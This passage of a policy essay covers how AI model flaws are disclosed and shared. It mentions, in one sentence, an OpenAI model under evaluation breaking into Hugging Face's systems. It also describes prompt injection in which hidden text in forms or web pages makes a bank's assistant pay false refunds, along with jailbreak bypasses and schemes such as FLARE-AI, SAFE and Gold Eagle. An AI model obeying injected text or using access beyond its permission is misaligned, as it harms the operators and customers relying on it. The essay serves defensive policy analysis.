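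A repair is usually a *mitigation*, a measure that makes a flaw harder to exploit without necessarily removing it. A retrained model might resist nine in ten of the known attacks, and an announcement could encourage people to look for those that still work. The 90-day rule is also hard to apply, because a complete repair might never come. For a behavioural flaw, it seems more sensible to base the deadline on how long operators need to narrow their permissions, which they can do whether or not the vendor has finished the repair.

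Some mitigations cause new problems. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Fable 5 suspension blocks some harmless coding requests. Fixes to ordinary software can also cause problems. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, on a security mailing list, Shephard (2026) discussed a flaw in cloud software that he considered critical, but he agreed that any fix might break many poorly configured systems. Model vendors will often face this problem because operators write their instructions around how the model behaves, including behaviour the vendor never promised.

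### Can a vendor justify an unannounced change?

Suppose the vendor changes its model to reject more of the instructions it finds inside documents. The bank's assistant, which reads refund forms containing the line "send the payment to this account", starts refusing one form in 50. Staff who don't know about the change may spend days looking for a mistake in their own software.

If the bank knew that the vendor had fixed a flaw, it could also search its records for refunds that an attacker might have triggered. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that users of hosted models often can't tell which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a flaw after it has been fixed.

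But advance notice can cost more than it saves. Suppose a warning a week before the repair would save each of the 100 operators $10,000 in costs from confusion, or $1 million in total, but would raise each one's chance of a $1 million loss by five percentage points. The expected extra loss is $5 million, so the vendor should keep quiet that week. An announcement after the repair is in place helps attackers much less. If it raises each operator's risk by half a percentage point, the expected loss is $500,000, and the announcement still saves operators most of the $1 million in confusion costs.

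A vendor can therefore justify leaving a change unannounced for a short time, when advance notice would reveal the flaw and operators could do little with it. Staying silent is much harder to justify weeks later. The vendor can also tell operators what a change does without explaining why it was made, for instance that the model may now refuse some forms containing payment instructions. That would spare the bank most of the confusion, and an attacker would learn little more from it than from a few test messages.

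### How much time is left?

Coordinated disclosure depends on defenders knowing about a flaw for some time before attackers do. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports three cases from spring 2026 in which defenders had very little lead time. All three come from Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare.

In one account, Anand reported a flaw that let shoppers complete purchases in an online store without paying. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A staff member who sorted the reports told him that once someone uses an AI tool to find a flaw, nearly identical reports arrive within days. Anand asked how many others had found the flaw and not reported it.

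In another, he compared the code of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, before and after newly released security patches. With a language model's help, he had a working exploit in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced specialists days.

The last case was a flaw in Linux called Dirty Frag. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux, so they could prepare patches together. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

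Anand chose these cases to make a point, and all of them involve ordinary software. The 30-minute figure is one result from someone with over a decade of experience. Eleven honest reports can't show how many attackers had found the flaw, and earlier RAND research found that attackers and defenders rarely discover the same flaws. But Dirty Frag is still a serious warning, because an embargo fails if even one outsider finds the flaw and publishes it.

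It is still possible to work on a flaw privately for longer. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a two-month response to two flaws in PHP. The company Calif had found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found and reported both.

Parallel discovery also takes up defenders' time, since someone has to read all eleven reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announces a programme to help maintainers of free software, acknowledges that many of them must sort more reports with the same resources.

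Anand wants researchers to set shorter deadlines, vendors to treat critical flaws as emergencies and administrators to install patches at once. The deadline example partly supports his call for shorter deadlines. If attackers find flaws so easily that losses while a flaw is secret rise from $50,000 to $500,000 a week, the best deadline falls from about 3.2 weeks to about 2.2. An even shorter deadline would do harm because the vendor would miss it.

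### The Oracle's Gambit argument

Landolt and colleagues go further in *The Oracle's Gambit*, published in July 2026. They argue that coordinated disclosure worked under three conditions, and that AI weakens each of them:

1. Attackers don't already know of the flaw. Cheap AI agents let many people discover it separately.
2. The vendor can write a patch before someone else finds the flaw. The same agents make rediscovery faster.
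3. Attackers need longer to turn a patch into an exploit than users need to install it. That work now takes hours, while installation still takes weeks.

If attackers will find the flaw anyway, keeping it secret protects nobody, and Canann's result would then favour publishing. Landolt and colleagues instead want AI companies to restore defenders' lost head start by giving them a new model before everyone else gets it.

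Their estimates show why this might work. In their model of the race, each step has a fixed weekly chance of success, *κ*, so it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. The table adds up these averages for a single flaw, from the start of the search to a working exploit for attackers and a tested, released patch for defenders.

| Models in use | Attacker has an exploit | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
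| Both use GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both use Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both use Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender uses Mythos, attacker uses Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Landolt and colleagues write that the attacker finishes first, but by their estimates this holds on average only from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Better models speed up both sides, but they speed up the attacker more because the newest model improved most at writing exploits. Giving the defender early access to the model puts the defender ahead again. Withholding it from everyone would not, because neither side would gain on the other.

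One calculation for the release of Mythos puts the best period of exclusive access at about 12 weeks if defenders have one flaw to deal with and 24 weeks if they have two. Anthropic gave selected partners early access, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

The exact periods deserve little weight because they depend on an assumed cost of delaying the release and on capability estimates from simulated experts. The calculation also assumes that the defender can watch the attacker's progress, that the attacker wants only to cause damage, and that the AI company counts the defender's losses in full. Landolt and colleagues accept that a real company may choose a shorter period than is best for society. Early access also fails if attackers gain it too, as US officials suspected a China-linked group had done with Mythos.

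The argument applies almost unchanged to downloaded weights. It is weaker for a hosted model, because the vendor doesn't have to wait for users to install a fix and may need only a few days before the flaw is made public.

### Will a vendor accept the report?

A researcher who finds a flaw may be too afraid to report it privately. Testing a hosted model means working on someone else's computers, often under terms of service that forbid bypassing safeguards. The vendor could close her account or sue her, and in the United States the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some unauthorised access a crime. She may instead stay silent or publish anonymously, and either is worse for operators than a private report. Researchers may also prefer to test downloaded weights on their own machines, which is legally safer but leaves hosted models with less outside testing.

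Vendors can reduce researchers' fear of legal action with a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take such action against researchers who follow the vendor's rules. Cattell and colleagues note that an established disclosure process also protects researchers by showing that they acted in good faith.

Vendors' disclosure policies don't always cover AI vulnerabilities. Piao, Li and Woods (2026), in *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64 per cent had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18 per cent explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Others excluded them or didn't mention them, which leaves researchers unsure whether they are covered. They also found that the policies concentrate on technical weaknesses, whereas most recorded AI incidents concern harmful content. Written policies don't establish how vendors treat reports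 in practice, and some vendors may accept reports of flaws that their policies don't mention.

OpenAI's policy on adding flaws to the CVE catalogue covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems and data. It excludes jailbreaks, invented answers and policy bypasses, which researchers should report through other channels. There is a case for excluding jailbreaks, since a catalogue with an entry for every wording that gets past a model's safeguards would be useless. But an operator that relies on the catalogue won't be warned of even a serious jailbreak. A prompt injection that leaks customer records could arguably be covered or excluded.

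### Does AI need its own disclosure system?

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, think adapting existing practice to AI security is "doomed to fail". Vendors keep their models and training data secret, so outsiders often can't check a reported flaw. Many weaknesses affect whole classes of models, which makes them hard to catalogue by product and version. It may also be unclear who is responsible for a flaw. If a bank fine-tunes a vendor's model and connects it to another company's search tool, each of the three can say the problem is someone else's. Reports of AI incidents are no substitute for reports of flaws, because they usually record who was harmed but not how the attack worked. Bieringer and colleagues want an independent body to oversee reporting and guide those affected.

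Cattell and colleagues proposed the less drastic step of extending the existing system. They would define a *flaw* as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. Vendors would have to publish those limits in more detail, and an independent panel would settle disputes. These changes would help with statistical flaws. One missed message doesn't show that a spam filter is faulty, but a simple method that gets most spam through does. At present a vendor can reject even a valid report by saying that its model's error rate is normal, and the researcher can't check.

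"Doomed to fail" seems too strong, because the existing system coped with EchoLeak, which got a CVE number although customers had no version to look up. A researcher can also report a flaw without seeing the weights, by sending the vendor her input and the model's answer. The objection about ownership is harder to answer. When one exploit works on several vendors' models, a report to one vendor leaves the others exposed, and that vendor has no obvious reason to warn its competitors.

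### A notice from a vendor to its operators

OpenAI's plan for critical flaws in widely used software, which Zorz describes, offers a starting point. The software's maintainers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways round it. Organisations that need time to prepare then get private access, governments become involved, and access widens further before the patch is released. Early access depends on an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each organisation gets only the details its work requires.

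A model vendor could send something like this invented notice after repairing the flaw that the researcher found.

> This security notice, sent to all operators on Tuesday at 15:00, concerns our hosted model and all downloaded copies before version 4.1. Text from outside your organisation can make an assistant take actions that its user did not ask for. You are at risk if your assistant reads web pages, emails or uploaded files and can also move money, delete data or send messages. We changed the hosted model at 14:00 today, and in our tests the attacks we know of now succeed in 3 of 1,000 attempts, down from 210. Other attacks may still work, and downloaded copies remain exposed until you install version 4.1. The new version may refuse some legitimate requests to act on instructions in a document, as it did for 1 in 400 such requests in our tests. You can return to the old version for two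 weeks, but it lacks the new protection. Until you have tested your assistant, we recommend having a person approve refunds, deletions and outgoing messages. We also recommend checking your records since 20 April for such actions that came soon after the assistant read outside text. We have found no attacks in our own records, but these do not show everything your assistant did. We will write again by Friday, or sooner if we learn of an attack.

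The notice gives the bank enough information to judge its risk and protect itself. It leaves out the wording of the attack, any working example and how the new protection recognises hostile text. Some operators need more detail. For example, a company that builds its own filter for downloaded copies may need sample attacks to test it, and the vendor could supply them if the company promises to keep them secret. OpenAI warns that even a careful notice about a software flaw gives something away. The same is true of a notice about a model's flaw, so the vendor should write it assuming that attackers will read it.

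| Situation | When operators should hear |
|---|---|
| No known attacks, and a hosted repair is days away | When the repair goes live, with earlier private notice for a few operators that could suffer or prevent the most harm |
| No known attacks, and no repair in sight | As soon as the vendor has useful advice on permissions |
| An attack has begun or the details have leaked | At once, with or without a repair |
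| Operators run downloaded copies | When the safer version is ready, or earlier if either of the two situations above applies |

The researcher should still set a date for publishing her own account. In OpenAI's plan the maintainers make the final decisions, but a model vendor that wants to keep its customers may find reasons to wait. Most operators will have had time to act within a few weeks of the notice. A public account that leaves out the working exploit would then let other researchers test whether the repair is as good as the vendor believes.

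## How can a warning reach everyone who uses the model?

A vendor can write to the customers it knows about, but other organisations may also use its model. Suppose 50 of the 100 operators rent the model directly from the vendor, 20 rent it through a cloud company, 20 run downloaded copies, and 10 bought a product that another company built on it. The vendor has addresses for the 50 direct customers, and the cloud company can forward the notice to its 20. There may be no list of the 20 that run downloaded copies, and the 10 that bought a finished product may not know which model it uses.

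If the same exploit works on other vendors' models, their operators need a warning too. Several schemes now try to share knowledge of such flaws between organisations. They all depend on the people who know of a flaw being willing to disclose it, and those people often have good reasons not to.

### Why do organisations keep quiet?

Suppose the bank discovers that hidden text on a web page made its assistant pay false refunds. If it tells other operators, the news may reach its customers, and some will leave. A written account of what went wrong could also help anyone who sues the bank. Say the report would save each of the other 99 operators $5,000, or $495,000 in total, but would raise the bank's chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit by three percentage points. Reporting would then cost the bank $30,000 on average and earn it nothing.

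The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, describes the same fears in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It expects sharing to lose its value quickly if companies think it will lead to penalties, lawsuits or an advantage for their rivals. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can legally oblige them to report to a regulator.

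Competition law may also discourage rival vendors from sharing warnings. If they meet to discuss a jailbreak and end up discussing release dates or prices, that could look like collusion. Even if they discuss only security, a cautious lawyer may advise them not to meet without clear rules.

Finally, a company may hope to learn from others without contributing. An exchange can require its members to report what they find, but it can't easily distinguish a member that found nothing from one that kept a finding to itself.

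### Does sharing replace security spending or encourage it?

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn extended Gordon and Loeb's work on security spending from a single firm to firms that share information. They found that firms sharing information spend less on security, because each can use what the others have learned. Security may still improve, depending on how useful the shared information is. But each firm would like to receive information without giving any, so the benefits may not appear unless something rewards firms for sharing.

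The earlier spending example can be extended to show how this works. On its own, an operator with a 10 per cent yearly risk of losing $1 million did best to spend $25,000, which halved the risk. Now suppose two such operators share their findings, and a dollar spent by one helps the other half as much as a dollar of its own. The risk of operator *i* is then 10 per cent divided by

1 + (*z*ᵢ + *z*ⱼ/2)/25,000,

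where *z*ᵢ is its own spending and *z*ⱼ is the other operator's. The table shows what each operator spends once it has adjusted to the other's choice, with this operator's figure first.

| | The other operator shares | The other operator keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| This operator shares | $16,700, $16,700 | $25,000, $12,500 |
| This operator keeps quiet | $12,500, $25,000 | $25,000, $25,000 |

Each operator's risk is 5 per cent in all four cases, so only the spending differs. If one operator shares, the other saves about $4,200 by keeping quiet, because the first then has to do more work itself and still passes on the results. If one keeps quiet, the other gains nothing by sharing. Both are therefore tempted to keep quiet, although each would save about $8,300 if both shared.

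Even when both operators share, they spend too little because neither counts the benefit to the other. Spending about $24,200 each would be best for the pair and would cut each operator's risk to 4.1 per cent.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about spending. In their model, sharing and investment encourage each other. The difference comes from their assumption that the firms compete for customers, who prefer safer products. Suppose $30,000 of security work would bring a firm 1,000 more customers. If the firm earns $25 from each, the work brings in only $25,000 and isn't worth doing. But if sharing makes both firms' products safer and customers will pay $10 more for them, the same work brings in $35,000. Gal-Or and Ghose also found that sharing is worth more to larger firms and in industries where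 competing products are more alike.

The bank and the airline are closer to the 2003 model, since they don't compete and mainly want to avoid losses. Lower spending isn't necessarily a bad sign for them. If the bank's report leads the vendor to repair the AI model, other operators can sensibly drop a filter they no longer need.

The 2005 model fits competing vendors better, but only if operators can tell which AI model is safer. Otherwise, a vendor gains little by helping its rivals improve their security. Both papers also assume that firms can use what they learn, which is only partly true of operators that rent a hosted model.

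### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

If a researcher finds that the refund exploit works on models from several vendors, she has to find the right form for each vendor and fill in much the same information each time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

They belong to the team behind FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool meant to replace all those forms with one. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, examined 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four were forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which accept reports only about the company's own systems. The others belonged to security coordinators, such as the US agency CISA, and to public databases of AI incidents. The survey found five recurring problems:

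1. Researchers often don't know the reporting channels exist or what happens to a report afterwards. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.
2. The systems disagree about what they accept and how to classify it. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its reward programme covers only three.
3. The forms ask for very different amounts of information, from 7 fields to 53. Most ask only for the model's name, though developers also need its version and how the user reached it.
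4. Reports rarely travel beyond the organisation that receives them. The researchers found little evidence that developers pass them to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.
5. Few systems explain what to do when evidence of a flaw is itself illegal to possess, as with images of child sexual abuse.

The team also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. FLARE-AI therefore requires only six answers but lets the reporter fill in up to 30 fields. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. If the reporter answers "yes" to the last one, the tool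 directs them to the proper authorities and does not accept the material.

Once the researcher has named the affected models, FLARE-AI suggests recipients, such as the models' developers, security coordinators and incident databases. She can remove any of them before sending the report, or download it and send it herself. The tool also produces a machine-readable version of the report, so recipients' staff don't have to copy it into their systems. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so there is no single collection of unrepaired flaws to attract thieves.

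When Zhu and colleagues released the tool, much of its delivery system was unfinished. On July 1, 2026, they called it a demo and said only a few organisations were receiving reports through it. For other organisations, it produced a list of recipients and a report to download. Security researchers had tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which helped the team correct confusing wording. Nobody has yet shown that the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

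Operators would benefit only indirectly even if delivery worked perfectly. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, about a tool the university's staff helped to build, notes that a flaw in one model may recur in dozens of products built on the same technology. But a report of the flaw goes to developers, coordinators and databases, and one of them would still have to warn the companies that sell those products. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work any flaws that spread through fine-tuning or hosted services.

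### How much of the 2025 proposal exists?

FLARE-AI grew out of a proposal that many of the same researchers published in March 2025. The proposal, summarised in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), called for a standard flaw report, legal wording that developers could adopt to protect honest researchers, rewards for finding flaws, and a central organisation to sort reports and coordinate the response. Participants at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference had already tried some of these ideas, filing reports on an AI model while an independent panel settled disputes.

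FLARE-AI supplies the standard report and a way to distribute it, but not an organisation with staff to check reports and pursue slow vendors. It also doesn't protect researchers from legal action. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* still found that researchers had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. It also said that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, which is plausible if the fix only has to block that particular technique.

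### What do the largest developers tell each other?

The Frontier Model Forum runs an information exchange that deals directly with flaws in models. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025, and the six companies in the pilot are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks and poisoned data, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum says it designed the legal arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and comply with competition law.

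If one vendor finds that hidden text can make its model issue refunds, it could use the exchange to warn the other five. Each could then test and repair its own model. The vendors could protect thousands of operators this way without telling any of them about the flaw, which also makes a leak less likely.

Operators that aren't developers get no warning from the exchange. The agreement also limits how members may use the information they receive. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents, but warning customers isn't one of them. A vendor that learns of a flaw from a rival may therefore be allowed to fix its own model but not to tell its operators about the danger. The full agreement may allow such warnings in an emergency.

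The narrow membership makes it easier for the six companies to trust one another, and the people who read the reports can change the models. But this membership excludes smaller vendors and those in other countries, whose models may have the same weaknesses. The Forum wants to add other developers and to explore sharing information with governments.

The Forum offers little evidence that its exchange works. It calls the first year "promising" and says the shared information led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't say how many reports were shared, how many repairs followed or how many days were saved. The Fable 5 case also raises doubt, because Amazon's chief executive took the bypass to the US Treasury Secretary even though Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the exchange. Public accounts don't establish whether Amazon used the exchange as well.

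### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed on August 4, 2026, would include many more companies. It would be a confidential place to report AI security incidents and certain near misses. The proposal came from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition for sharing security tools. The chip company Nvidia had announced the alliance in July, after an OpenAI model under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face earlier that month.

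The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a group that would analyse each incident, look for recurring failures, and publish advice and tests that any organisation could use. SAFE would cover both open and proprietary systems, and no single vendor would control its findings. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft proposal.

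The timetable below combines details from Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline for the member | What it must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate |
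| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

Under the draft, members would have to report an incident even if nobody intended harm, and even if the company believed its AI was working in a simulated environment. They would also have to preserve evidence, including the model's inputs, actions and permissions. That evidence would be especially useful for investigating prompt injections that nobody can reproduce later.

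SAFE is the only scheme discussed here that would give members a timetable for warning customers about AI incidents. But the 72-hour rule applies to customers whose data may have been exposed. If an attacker has hit the bank but not yet tried the airline, the airline may not count as "affected", even though it uses the same model. It might have to wait for the preliminary account or SAFE's general advice. A better rule for shared flaws would count every operator with the vulnerable model and the relevant permissions as affected.

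The draft provides no safe harbour from lawsuits or regulators. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as saying that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights", and points out that a claimant's lawyer could demand the evidence members preserve. The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. TinyFish objects that NASA removes identities before a report enters its database, and that SAFE has no comparable process yet.

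Full immunity would create a different problem, because vendors would lose the incentive to be careful that liability gives them. A narrower protection could stop claimants from using the SAFE report itself in court but let them prove the same facts from other records. Reporting would then do little harm to the vendor or to a victim's claim.

### Has anyone adopted SAFE?

SAFE was a request for comments in August, and the alliance does not appear to have announced a final version since. There is also no public evidence that the exchange has received a report or warned an operator. Members would follow the deadlines if they adopted the draft, but are not currently required to meet them.

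SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that the alliance had more than 120 members within about a week of its founding. The Linux Foundation now runs the alliance and vets applicants. But Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) noted in October that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were not members. Without these companies, SAFE would miss many of the most important incidents unless the companies' customers reported them.

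Tech.eu also asked whether members would share information with their rivals. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said the alliance's success depended on its participants and accepted that companies would ask whether sharing was in their interest. He pointed to hundreds of companies waiting for approval. That shows demand for membership, but a company may join mainly to read what others report.

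### What does Gold Eagle handle?

The US government's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, was designed to deal with flaws that AI finds in other software, rather than flaws shared by AI models themselves. President Trump ordered its creation on June 2, 2026. It launched on July 14, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*.

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to check its payment system and finds an error in a free library that thousands of companies use. The library's maintainers can correct the error, and Gold Eagle is meant to help them and their users do it quickly. But if hidden text makes the bank's AI assistant pay refunds, the flaw is in the model, and no library update will remove it. An error in LiteLLM would be like the one in the payment library, because LiteLLM is ordinary software.

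Maintainers need help handling the flaws that people find with AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption project, used to get about nine security messages a month and now gets roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Over two months, industry groups announced at least five projects to help.

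*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes Gold Eagle, which the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage and companies join voluntarily. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws, checks them, removes duplicates and decides which are most urgent. It then sends the results to software vendors, government agencies and companies that run critical infrastructure. Disclosure goes through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Gold Eagle doesn't replace the usual ways of reporting a flaw or an attack.

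A clearinghouse for model flaws could do similar work. If eleven researchers report the same jailbreak, the clearinghouse should confirm that it is one flaw, test it on other vendors' models and tell each vendor once. Distributing repairs would be easier for hosted models, but ranking the flaws would be harder, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed.

### What do Gold Eagle's critics say?

The White House (2026) promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before" and said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

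Other critics objected to what the announcement left out. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the government had not said which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. It also stressed that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them. Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found no guidance on how companies could take part or what confidentiality they would have. By September, CISA had published some guidance on how the clearinghouse relates to VINCE, which partly answers this criticism.

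Winning companies' trust may be harder than giving them guidance. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that success depends on whether companies trust the system enough to share what they find. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* raises the question of who will get access to a bank's data and what they can use it for. Banks have reason to ask, because the Treasury helps run the clearinghouse and also supervises parts of the financial industry. The order also names the director of the National Security Agency, and after the Shadow Brokers leak, companies may want a promise that the agency won't exploit flaws they report.

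A later government project could add to the confusion. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that the force left out CISA, the agency with the most direct role in handling vulnerability reports. A vendor with an urgent flaw to report might therefore not know which office to call.

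### Does the law protect companies that share?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect companies that share signs of an attack, or ways to defend against one, with Gold Eagle or with each other. It shields them from some lawsuits, offers protection under competition law and limits what regulators can do with the information. These provisions address three of the main reasons companies keep quiet, but not the fear of embarrassment.

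The law behind this protection was originally due to expire in September 2025, but Congress has extended it to December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, and 35 business associations asked Congress on November 1 to keep that extension. By then, the bill had stalled in the Senate. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on speech.

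Short extensions of legal protection are awkward for an exchange that needs years to build trust. A vendor deciding in November whether to join can't know what protection it will have in January. The exchange can require confidentiality in the contracts between its members, but those contracts can't stop a regulator or an injured customer from taking action.

It is also less certain that the law covers every report about a model. A company that describes an attack on its assistant seems to be sharing the kind of information Congress had in mind. A company that reports strange behaviour with no attacker involved, as SAFE might require, has a weaker case for being covered. Wiley Rein advises companies to check with a lawyer before relying on the law for these new schemes.

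### How do the schemes compare?

| | FLARE-AI | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE (proposed) | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Flaws and incidents in AI systems | Flaws and dangerous capabilities in advanced models | AI incidents and near misses | Flaws that AI finds in software |
| Who may join | Anyone may write a report | Six large developers so far | Companies that the alliance approves | AI developers and infrastructure companies, voluntarily |
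| Do operators receive warnings? | Not directly | No | Affected ones would | Some do, about ordinary software |
| Protection for those who report | Anonymity and control over recipients, but no legal shield | A private agreement with limits on use | Confidentiality, but no safe harbour | Probably the 2015 law, while it lasts |
| Public evidence of use | A demo with a few recipients in July 2026 | Claims of improvements, without figures | None | A claim that intake has begun, without figures |

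FLARE-AI is the most useful of the four today for the researcher with the refund exploit, because she can prepare one report for several vendors, even if she has to send some copies herself. The Forum's exchange is probably the quickest way for a member to alert the other large developers, but neither it nor FLARE-AI gets a warning to the bank.

SAFE could get a warning to everyone who uses the model if its members adopted the draft and treated every exposed operator as affected. It would work much better with the large developers that have so far stayed out. Microsoft belongs to both SAFE and the Forum, and the Forum says it wants its exchange to work with others. An agreement that let members pass a short, harmless version of a warning from the Forum to SAFE would connect the companies that can repair the models with many of those that use them.
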